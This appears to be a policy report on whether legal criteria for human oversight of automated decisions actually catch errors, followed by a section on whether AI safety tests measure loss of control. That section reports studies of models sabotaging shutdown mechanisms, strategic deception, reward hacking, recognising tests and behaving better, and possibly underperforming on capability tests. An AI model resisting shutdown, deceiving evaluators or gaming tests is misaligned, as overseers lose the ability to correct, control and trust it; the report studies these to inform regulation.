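| Stand-in | Show that the office has done something | Nothing beyond the officer's presence |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Processing times |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | The payroll |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Whether claimants get their questions answered |

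One officer can fill several roles at once, and some roles conflict. An officer who stops to explain each refusal to the claimant has less time to find errors. An inspector who only counts errors tests only the corrective role and gives an office no credit for treating claimants with respect. This is the argument from values again, but it is less troubling if the law says that its test covers only error correction and leaves the other roles to other rules.

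Crootof's paper on weapons also proposes a partial definition. She would leave "meaningful human control" largely open but require any interpretation to meet a minimum standard based on the laws of war. Those laws already require attackers to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. She would reject any interpretation that increased the risk to soldiers and civilians for the sake of more human control. States could still debate what the term requires beyond that minimum.

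A regulator could do something similar for the benefits office by listing arrangements that never count as meaningful involvement, such as a review after the letter has gone out. An inspector could enforce that list without a full definition. If challenged, an office that avoided everything on the list would still have to persuade a court that its oversight was meaningful.

A busy office may treat the minimum listed in a partial definition as its whole duty. The regulator can state that meeting the minimum doesn't prove compliance, but then the office loses some of the certainty that makes a precise rule attractive.

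## Do reviewers who meet the legal conditions catch the machine's errors?

Regulators who define oversight by the reviewer's competence, authority, information and time assume that a reviewer who has all four will usually notice when the machine is wrong. Experiments suggest that competence and authority aren't enough, because professionals with both still accept many bad recommendations. Reviewers seem to do better when they have information that the machine lacks or has wrong. But no published study appears to have compared reviewers who meet a complete legal list, such as the UK regulator's five criteria, with reviewers who don't, so the available evidence comes from studies of single conditions.

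A dozen common assumptions about oversight are often false, according to the EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). They include the beliefs that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that reviewers feel free to overrule the system, that they know what to do when it fails, and that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. The EDPS illustrates most of these assumptions with one case of failure each. The cases show how oversight can fail, but measuring how often it fails requires studies with comparison groups.

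### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran such a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a small loan to pay back. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose which of these people to "hire" or lend to. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well.

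Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

The people overseeing the generic AI had much of what the law requires. They worked in the relevant field, could overrule the AI without asking anyone, and could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers had also told them that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. They still followed it as readily as the other group followed the fair AI. Professionals who decided alone had favoured women, but those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

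The professionals gave the AI's advice little weight, so this was not blind trust. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In an early summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024), a team within the Commission, wrote that the overseers had largely ignored the AI's advice. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. They made poor use of good advice, but the slight influence of bad advice was still enough to turn their average choice against women.

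The experiment is weaker evidence about whether reviewers notice inaccurate predictions. It paid participants for picking good performers, and the generic AI predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one (about 91% accuracy against 85%, in the team's own checks). A professional who cared only about the money had no reason to correct the generic AI. But many real employers set similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, neither of which the experiment had given them.

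The EU Policy Lab (2025) later concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That conclusion is reasonable for this kind of oversight, where a person looks at one pair of applicants at a time. Discrimination is hard to see in a single pair, because there may be a good reason to prefer the man. Someone who looked at all the choices together would have found it easily.

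### Advice that fits what the reviewer already thinks

If people have automation bias, they should follow a machine's advice more readily than a human's. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

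In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's. But in the second, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

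In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, the researchers found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If they are right, reviewers can learn to resist biased advice, though perhaps only after a national scandal, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

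The comparison with a human expert also limits what these experiments can show. People might follow wrong advice from both sources far too often, and the researchers would still find no automation bias, even though a benefits claimant would lose the money whichever source was wrong.

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found similar behaviour among Dutch police officers who were given recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. An officer with sound intuition would therefore correct some of the machine's mistakes, but a prejudiced officer would override fair recommendations.

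Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reviewers are meant to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. A reviewer who watched carefully for this bias could still accept every recommendation that confirmed a stereotype, so the warning would need to cover both tendencies.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments can measure missed errors more directly, because researchers know the right answer and can deliberately include wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

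Wrong suggestions affected the less experienced radiologists more, though. In the published results, the most experienced group rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from about 80% to about 20%. The most experienced radiologists were therefore more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right when the suggestion was wrong, but they still made errors in more than half of those cases.

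In a 2021 experiment also cited by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Some cases came with recommendations from a machine-learning system. The clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation. Article 14 requires that a reviewer be able to interpret the system's output correctly, and these clinicians probably felt they could.

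No patient was at risk in either experiment. In a clinic, the doctors might have been more careful, but they might also have been more tired. Medical AI has improved a great deal since 2021 and 2023, so doctors today presumably see wrong advice less often. It's less clear that they have become better at recognising it, and rarer errors may even be harder to catch. The EDPS describes a well-documented decline in vigilance among people who monitor systems that seldom fail.

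### What a reviewer adds on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as at the benefits office.

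Hedges' g measures differences in standard deviations, so researchers can use it to compare results from different tasks. People working with an AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as most reviewers do, the difference from the better of the two was −0.27.

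These averages combine two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study in which the AI was equally accurate on both tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | Change from adding the person to the AI |
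|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a likely explanation: people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. The pooled data can't confirm this hypothesis.

The legal lists cover whether the reviewer understands the system and is competent to oversee it, but not whether the reviewer is better at the task than the system. Someone could meet these conditions and still be worse than the software at judging fake reviews. In a 1983 passage that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

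The average of −0.23 comes from systems that are now at least three years old, so it may not apply to current ones. If the link with relative ability still holds, better AI would increase the number of tasks where reviewers reduce accuracy. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so reviewers who reduce it could still be worth having if they stopped the worst mistakes.

Showing the AI's confidence and explaining its output made no significant difference on average, and whether the participants were experts had no clear effect either. The EDPS recommends both confidence scores and explanations, though it warns that explanations can also increase over-reliance. On this evidence, an inspector shouldn't give an office much credit for using either unless the office has tested them on its own reviewers.

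The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular office. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI couldn't do alone. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each was better at. Those three showed a small gain (g = 0.22), but with so few results the gain could easily be due to chance.

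### Child-welfare screeners with records of their own

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a program that gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If the program predicted a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

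The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros for facts about a family's history, so workers had seen scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. The workers had changed their decisions when the program was introduced, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when departing from it meant asking a supervisor.

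These workers knew what the caller had told them and could open the county's own records on the family, and neither source depended on the score. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in its summary of the study that this access let them take account of correct information that the program had miscalculated. A worker could correct the fault's effects without noticing the fault, because somebody who read in the file that a child had previously been in care would have wanted to investigate regardless of the score.

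The study doesn't measure what share of errors the workers caught in the sense used by performance tests. The "correct" score was itself only a prediction about a child, and most of the wrong scores were close to it. The researchers used past records, so they couldn't vary the workers' access to information to see what happened without it. The program was also a simple statistical model from 2016. A worker today might get a fluent written summary of the family's file and could be less inclined to open the file itself.

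Two newer field trials randomised whether staff saw a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied workers who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. In a sample of 4,681, access to the score cut hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. The benefits were greater for disadvantaged groups, and Black children came under less surveillance. Workers examined other relevant information more closely when they had the score.

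An earlier version of that paper reported that workers who had the score became less likely to investigate families with high predicted risk and more likely to investigate those with low predicted risk. Fewer children were ending up in hospital, but an inspector who measured agreement with the score would have concluded that the workers were misusing it or that it was worthless.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, followed 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, also in Pennsylvania. Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual case records arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

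Both trials compare child-protection staff who have a score with staff who don't. Understandably, neither includes a group of children whose cases the program decided alone. The trials are good evidence that a score can help staff, but they can't show how much harm staff prevented by overruling it, which is what lawmakers need to know when they write rules on oversight.

In a recruitment study, researchers did compare people with the AI alone. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer between men and women than the AI's, and that more deliberation led to fairer lists. Recruiters who looked through the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves produced the fairest lists. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could only pick one of the two applicants on the screen and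 could not search for others.

### Reviewers in ordinary offices

Reviewers in most experiments have more time and freedom than they would have at work. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the process was a way to speed up payment for routine procedures that patients had already had.

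If the figure is right, the doctors couldn't have read the files, even though they were well qualified and had full authority. At that speed, the officer in the invented benefits office would finish the week's 100 claims in two minutes.

Reviewers can also have formal authority that they cannot use in practice. Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the power to change the result, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The EDPS also says some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, many employees passed debt notices without proper review because their targets were based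 on the number of notices issued.

Organisations describe their own checking more favourably. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a UK government survey of organisations that use AI. In the survey, 84% said they check the AI's outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% said they had no oversight. The survey covered all kinds of AI, including many uses that involve no decision about a person, and an organisation could count a quick glance as a check.

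These figures are hard to reconcile with what the ICO heard from 30 employers, many of whom were probably taking solely automated decisions about job applicants without realising it. Both could be accurate. If staff skim a shortlist after the software has rejected everyone else, the employer might honestly tell a survey that it checks outputs, even though no one looked at the rejected applicants. Neither source includes an independent measure of how many errors the checks found.

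### Approving an agent's actions

People who use AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on a computer, may face far more approval requests than a benefits officer has files. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can request the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests, and said it automated some approvals partly because constant requests tire users.

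A high rate of agreement is even less informative here than in the SCHUFA case, because harmful requests are presumably rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that users approve 93% of the harmless ones. Their overall approval rate is 92.9% if they stop every harmful request and 93.0% if they approve harmful requests as readily as the rest. Even if Anthropic published the rate to one decimal place, readers would struggle to tell careful users from careless ones.

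In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop).

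This might be better oversight, since a person who has stopped clicking "yes" has more attention left for what the agent is doing. It might also mean that experienced users find out about a bad action only after it has happened. We can't tell which from the interruptions, because people interrupt for many reasons, such as having thought of a better plan. A test would have to plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users stop. Somebody other than the company that makes the agent should probably run the test, since the company has an interest in the result.

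### Which conditions make a difference

The legal lists present their conditions as a set, but the evidence varies widely from one condition to another. Some of the conditions below come from laboratory studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues or by the EDPS.

| Condition | Evidence | Apparent effect on catching errors |
|---|---|---|
| Being better at the task than the AI | Comparison across 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues | Large |
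| Experience in the field | Radiologists with different levels of experience | Helpful, but most planted errors still got through |
| Explanations | Vaccaro and colleagues; the experiment on 220 clinicians | None on average; harmful when simple and attached to wrong advice |
| A display of the AI's confidence | Vaccaro and colleagues | None on average |
| A warning that the AI may discriminate | Gaudeul and colleagues | No sign of any, though the researchers never tested the same AI without the warning |
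| Time pressure | Earlier studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues | Probably harmful |
| Having to answer to others for the decision | Earlier studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues | Helpful |
| Seeing the system fail during training | Research cited by the EDPS | Helpful |
| Independent information | Allegheny County; the recruiters | Promising, but no study here varied it alone |
| Targets and penalties | Robodebt; Poland; interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues | Probably large, but again no study here varied them |

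The conditions that are easiest to write into a law or a product manual, such as explanations and warnings, have some of the weakest evidence behind them. Those with the most promising field evidence, such as independent information and relaxed targets, take more time and work. Somebody has to collect the information and the reviewer has to read it, and reviewers with relaxed targets process fewer cases.

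The benefits office could already add files that the system got wrong to its officers' training and abolish any penalty for overrides. It could also borrow from airport security, where software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals and tells the operator at once whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends this kind of exercise because it keeps reviewers alert. If the office planted errors this way, it would have to be careful about also using them to measure performance, because officers who constantly practise on planted errors may do better on those than on real ones.

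The best time for the officer to see the system's recommendation is less clear. The EDPS suggests that reviewers could record their own judgement first, as some radiologists do, so that the machine can't influence it. But the recruiters in the NERDS study did best when they saw the AI's suggestions first. The two tasks may explain the difference. A recruiter can add people to the AI's list, whereas the benefits officer has to reach one answer and could easily settle on the system's suggestion after seeing it early.

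### A trial that could settle it

A government could test the legal conditions directly by planting errors in files that affect no real claimant and randomly assigning officers to two groups. The first group would work under conditions that clearly met the ICO's draft criteria. They might have 15 minutes for each file, the claimant's original documents, training on the system's weak points and no paperwork for overrides. The second group would have the job title of reviewer but only three minutes for each file and a summary of the case, and they would have to write a report each time they disagreed with the system.

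If each officer reviewed 100 files, 20 of them with a wrong recommendation, the trial would need about 44 officers to detect a rise in the hit rate from 25% to 40%. Independent decisions would require 300 planted errors, but decisions by the same officer tend to resemble one another. With moderate resemblance (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the required number of errors is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, giving 870.

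A slightly larger trial could also test which conditions matter. It could vary whether officers have 3 or 15 minutes, whether they see a summary or the full documents, and whether each override requires a report, which makes eight combinations. Six officers in each would give 48 officers and 4,800 files, roughly the size of the two child-protection trials. This would be enough to estimate the average effect of each choice, but not to establish whether extra time helps only officers who have the full documents. Detecting an effect of that kind, if it were as large as the others, would take about four times as many officers.

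The researchers would also need to count how often officers overrule correct recommendations, since officers with more time might simply overrule more often. If those officers caught many more errors without overruling more correct recommendations, a regulator could reasonably treat the legal conditions as a proxy for results and debate only where to set the pass mark. If the two groups did equally badly, the conditions would have to be justified by what claimants are owed, such as having a person read their file, and the office would need another way to find its 20 wrong refusals a week.

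## Do tests of AI models measure loss of control?

Nobody can run a trial to measure loss of control directly, because it would mean letting AI systems escape human control to see how often it happens. By contrast, a government could test human oversight by randomly assigning benefits officers to different working conditions and counting the errors they miss. For loss of control, developers and regulators instead test for stand-ins, such as whether a model deceives people or ignores an instruction to stop. These tests have found real warning signs, but a good result is only weak evidence that people will keep control of a model, and a bad result usually has more than one plausible explanation.

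### From a score to a legal term

Suppose a model ignores an instruction to stop in 20 of 100 trials. To connect that score to "loss of control" in the EU's Code of Practice, a regulator has to make three inferences, each of which could be wrong.

- From the score to a property of the model: the regulator might infer that the model tends to avoid shutdown. This would be a mistake if the model had misunderstood the instruction, or was acting out a role that the test suggested.
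- From the property to a threat scenario: a model that tends to avoid shutdown is dangerous only if it also has the skill and access to keep running against people's wishes, and if other safeguards fail.
- From the scenario to the legal term: suppose the model kept a company's booking system running for an hour after staff told it to stop. This might count under the EU Code, which covers people losing the ability to shut a model down reliably. It wouldn't be a reportable loss of control in California unless somebody was hurt. It wouldn't fit the International AI Safety Report's definition either, if engineers knew all along how to regain control.

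The first inference also depends on the kind of test. A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries, so a model could pass by deliberately underperforming. A test of tendencies measures what a model does when it has a choice, so a model could pass by behaving better than usual.

### Nineteen studies and eight properties

Uuk and colleagues examined how well the published evidence supports the first of these inferences and, to some extent, the second. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that appear in published threat scenarios, making 25 assessments because some studies covered several properties.

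For each assessment, three of the team separately rated the study's construct, content and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating counted. The ratings and the direction of the finding then determined a verdict:

- If any of the three ratings was "insufficient", the evidence was "speculative", whichever way it pointed.
- If at least two were "reasonable" and none was "insufficient", the property was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".
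- Otherwise it was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

The overall verdict on a property follows the best studies unless others contradict them. On autonomous replication, for instance, one study found that models could copy themselves, while another tested the component tasks and found that models fell short. Each study had one "reasonable" rating and two "caution" ratings. Because their findings conflicted, the overall verdict was "speculative".

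The table gives the verdicts, along with the range that Uuk and colleagues thought stricter or more generous raters might reach.

| Property | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Range with other raters | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible | Success at technical tasks may not carry over to dangerous ones |
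| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible | Neither study tested the whole process against realistic obstacles |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits training but not later use) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible | The behaviour may have been random or inconsistent |
| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible | The subjects were cooperative and the settings narrow |
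| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible | The training or prompts were artificial |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible | The models may have been playing a role in a staged crisis |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible | Models may have memorised public tests |
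| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible | Most studies told or nudged models to pursue a goal |

Uuk and colleagues describe the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. A property that almost certainly exists could still be only "weakly plausible" if researchers had tested it badly. The team also did not try to calculate how the eight properties might combine, because no validated model of this exists.

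The verdicts don't help much with ranking the properties. Goal misgeneralisation has one supporting study and strategic deception has six, yet both are rated "weakly plausible". Nearly 79% of the individual ratings were "caution", so studies with positive findings usually ended up in the same category. All three raters agreed on 45 of the 75 ratings and split two to one on 29. Their agreement was only 0.24 out of a possible 1 on a standard measure, and 0.67 on another that allows for one rating being so common. The raters may also have influenced each other indirectly, because AI models listed possible problems with each study and the team set no strict rule to keep those lists out of the human scoring.

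No study was rated higher than "caution" for external validity. A positive finding could still reach the top category, because that requires only two "reasonable" ratings out of three. Five positive assessments were rated "reasonable" for construct validity but missed the top category because their tests covered only part of the property. Researchers could therefore strengthen the evidence considerably by testing more aspects of each property, even if they can't make the tests much more realistic.

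The team gave priority to influential work, so its choice of studies probably favoured striking results. Uuk and colleagues point out that this makes the modest overall verdict more notable. However, the studies cover only models available up to mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The assessment also excludes passive loss of control and models that are unpredictable but do not seek power.

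### A dispute about shutdown

Shutdown tests show how hard even the first inference can be. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, reported that some models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Some did so even after being told to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, offered a simpler explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They suspected that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and couldn't tell which took priority.

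The researchers recreated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. The model complied immediately in 7% of runs when the shutdown notice came without warning, and in 84% when the instructions had mentioned it in advance. Compliance rose to 100% when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over everything else, and stayed there when they also said that a newer model would replace this one. The same wording produced full compliance in two OpenAI models, over 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time if the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems.

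Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including looking through some files first or trying to save work, so the 7% figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Two laboratories could therefore report very different scores for the same behavior.

Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the test and confirmed that it reduced resistance less than their own wording did. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports the Palisade team's later tests of 13 models. Three, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs at first. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for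 Grok 4. The strongest wording cut Grok 4's rate to 2%.

Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he doesn't think this shows that future models would resist when their actions threatened a catastrophe. He notes that the models in the test had no way to cause significant harm, that the evidence comes from a single task, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

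A commenter on the DeepMind post raised a different objection, that the models might have recognised that staying on would help them reach their goal but put explicit instructions first. Developers can't write an explicit instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find, so the fact that this one worked may not be very reassuring. Rajamanoharan and Nanda agree that their wording isn't a general remedy, and they don't rule out a mild preference for survival. They claim only that this test can't reveal one, because small changes in wording affect the results so much.

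The two sides disagree mostly about the models' motives, which matter less for the legal term. The EU Code's criterion is whether people can reliably shut a model down. If compliance depends on someone finding the right words in advance, control is not fully reliable, even if the model isn't trying to preserve itself. Rajamanoharan and Nanda treat this as a real risk of accidents. But the test doesn't establish that control was lost, since it measured only how models responded to a notice in a simulated setting.

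### How companies set thresholds

Developers also have to decide which test results should lead them to add safeguards. Google and OpenAI define capability levels that are meant to come before a loss of control. The table paraphrases those in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Company and level | When a model reaches it |
|---|---|
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | It can use details of its setting and get around basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control |
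| Google: acceleration of AI research | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Google: automation of AI research | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost |
| OpenAI: tier 1 | It reliably completes complex tasks, though not at an expert's level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| OpenAI: tier 2 | It roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods |
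| OpenAI: tier 3 | It surpasses leading experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

OpenAI's definition of loss of control repeats the EU Code's wording about directing, modifying or shutting down a model. It also covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI's tiers, however, describe a model's abilities. A very capable model could reach tier 3 while people still fully controlled it, and a much weaker one could do serious damage if somebody gave it too much access. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

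Each tier also combines general skill with the ability to deceive. A model that wrote software as well as an expert but couldn't hide anything from its monitors would meet half the description of tier 2, and it's unclear under the framework which tier such a model belongs in.

A model that can reliably evade evaluations may also be able to hide that ability from its evaluators. OpenAI could confirm tier 2 if a model cooperated with a request to evade detection. If the model didn't demonstrate the ability, evaluators would have to work out whether it lacked the ability or chose not to show it.

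Google's first level depends partly on how much its evaluators know. If a better test let them rule out more dangers, a model might drop below the level without changing. This is sensible, because uncertainty leads to more checks. Once a model reaches the level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk. It can accept that risk if safeguards have reduced it enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies that the risk depends on.

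Anthropic relies more on a written argument. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy set capability levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports that cover all its deployed models. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July also has rules for external review of the reports.

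Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) treats sabotage by a model as a threat and assesses how serious it is by arguing for a series of claims. These cover experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates and the results of alignment tests. This approach can use evidence that no single score includes. It also gives regulators more work, because they have to judge whether the argument is sound as well as whether the model passed the tests.

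Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists loss of control as one of three areas of catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats. Meta added loss of control when it updated the framework, and it now also publishes safety and preparedness reports.

Companies often revise these documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company uses alongside the one in the table, requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability and even during development for one with "Critical" capability. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A regulator who based a legal definition on a company's threshold would have to decide whether to update the definition whenever the company revised its policy.

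### Models that recognise a test

When asked, frontier models can distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance, according to research reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

Models' ability to recognise tests matters if it changes how they behave. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested this by altering models' written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about the situation, and decreased when they added a statement that this was a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) calls this direct evidence that awareness of a test affects measured safety.

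Other results are less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models. In another, the effect varied between models in size and direction. Training may also teach models about evaluations and make them behave more safely in tests without mentioning the tests. If so, a developer can't solve the problem by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

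Suspicion of a test might even make a model look worse. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini often wondered whether getting round the notice was the real puzzle. When it failed to comply, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found such thoughts in 33% of the runs without advance warning and 89% of the runs with one. These figures can't establish that suspicion caused the failures, because they don't include how often Gemini had such thoughts when it complied. But they make it hard to apply a simple correction, such as assuming that real behaviour is always a little worse than test behaviour.

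More realistic tests would help, but there is a limit to how realistic tests of the most dangerous properties can be. A fully realistic test of autonomous replication would presumably give a model money, access to real servers and a genuine chance of escaping. Uuk and colleagues think that high external validity may be unachievable under responsible research practices. In their view, this would explain the weak evidence without suggesting that models lack the ability. They therefore want regulators not to demand evidence as mature as that for risks with simpler causes.

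A claim doesn't become better supported because it is dangerous to test, which is a good reason not to treat "weakly plausible" as "probably true". But a regulator can reasonably pay for monitoring and independent tests before knowing whether a claim is true, especially if a mistake might be irreversible. Uuk and colleagues recommend both, along with incident reports from real use. They warn that people might not detect the most severe cases in time, or at all.

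### What a regulator can infer from a pass

A model that complies in all 1,000 trials of a test could still fail about 0.3% of the time under the same conditions. At that rate, it would ignore about 3,000 of a million similar instructions.

How well a pass predicts safe behaviour in real use depends on how likely a dangerous model is to pass the same test. Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would resist shutdown in real use, and that a safe model would always pass. If a dangerous model had a 20% chance of passing, a pass would lower the regulator's estimate to about 2%. If a dangerous model could recognise the test and had a 90% chance of passing, a pass would lower the estimate only to about 9%.

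Regulators could roughly estimate that chance in the way an inspector might test a benefits office, by planting known errors. Researchers already train "model organisms", which are models with a known hidden flaw or goal, to study them. A developer could run its safety tests on several of these models and report how many the tests caught. The result would probably overstate how well the tests work, because planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Still, a test that missed most of the planted flaws would deserve very little trust.

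A pass on a capability test is stronger evidence if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. Even then, others may later find better tools or prompts, so OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment if its assessment finds that the model has reached none of Google's levels. The assessment can draw on expert judgement and outside evidence as well as tests, but an undetected ability would still undermine the decision.

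A regulator should want to know how the developer defined a failure, how many wordings of the test it tried, and how it dealt with the possibility that the model recognized the test. The test results apply only to the version of the model that the developer tested, with the tools and permissions it had at the time.

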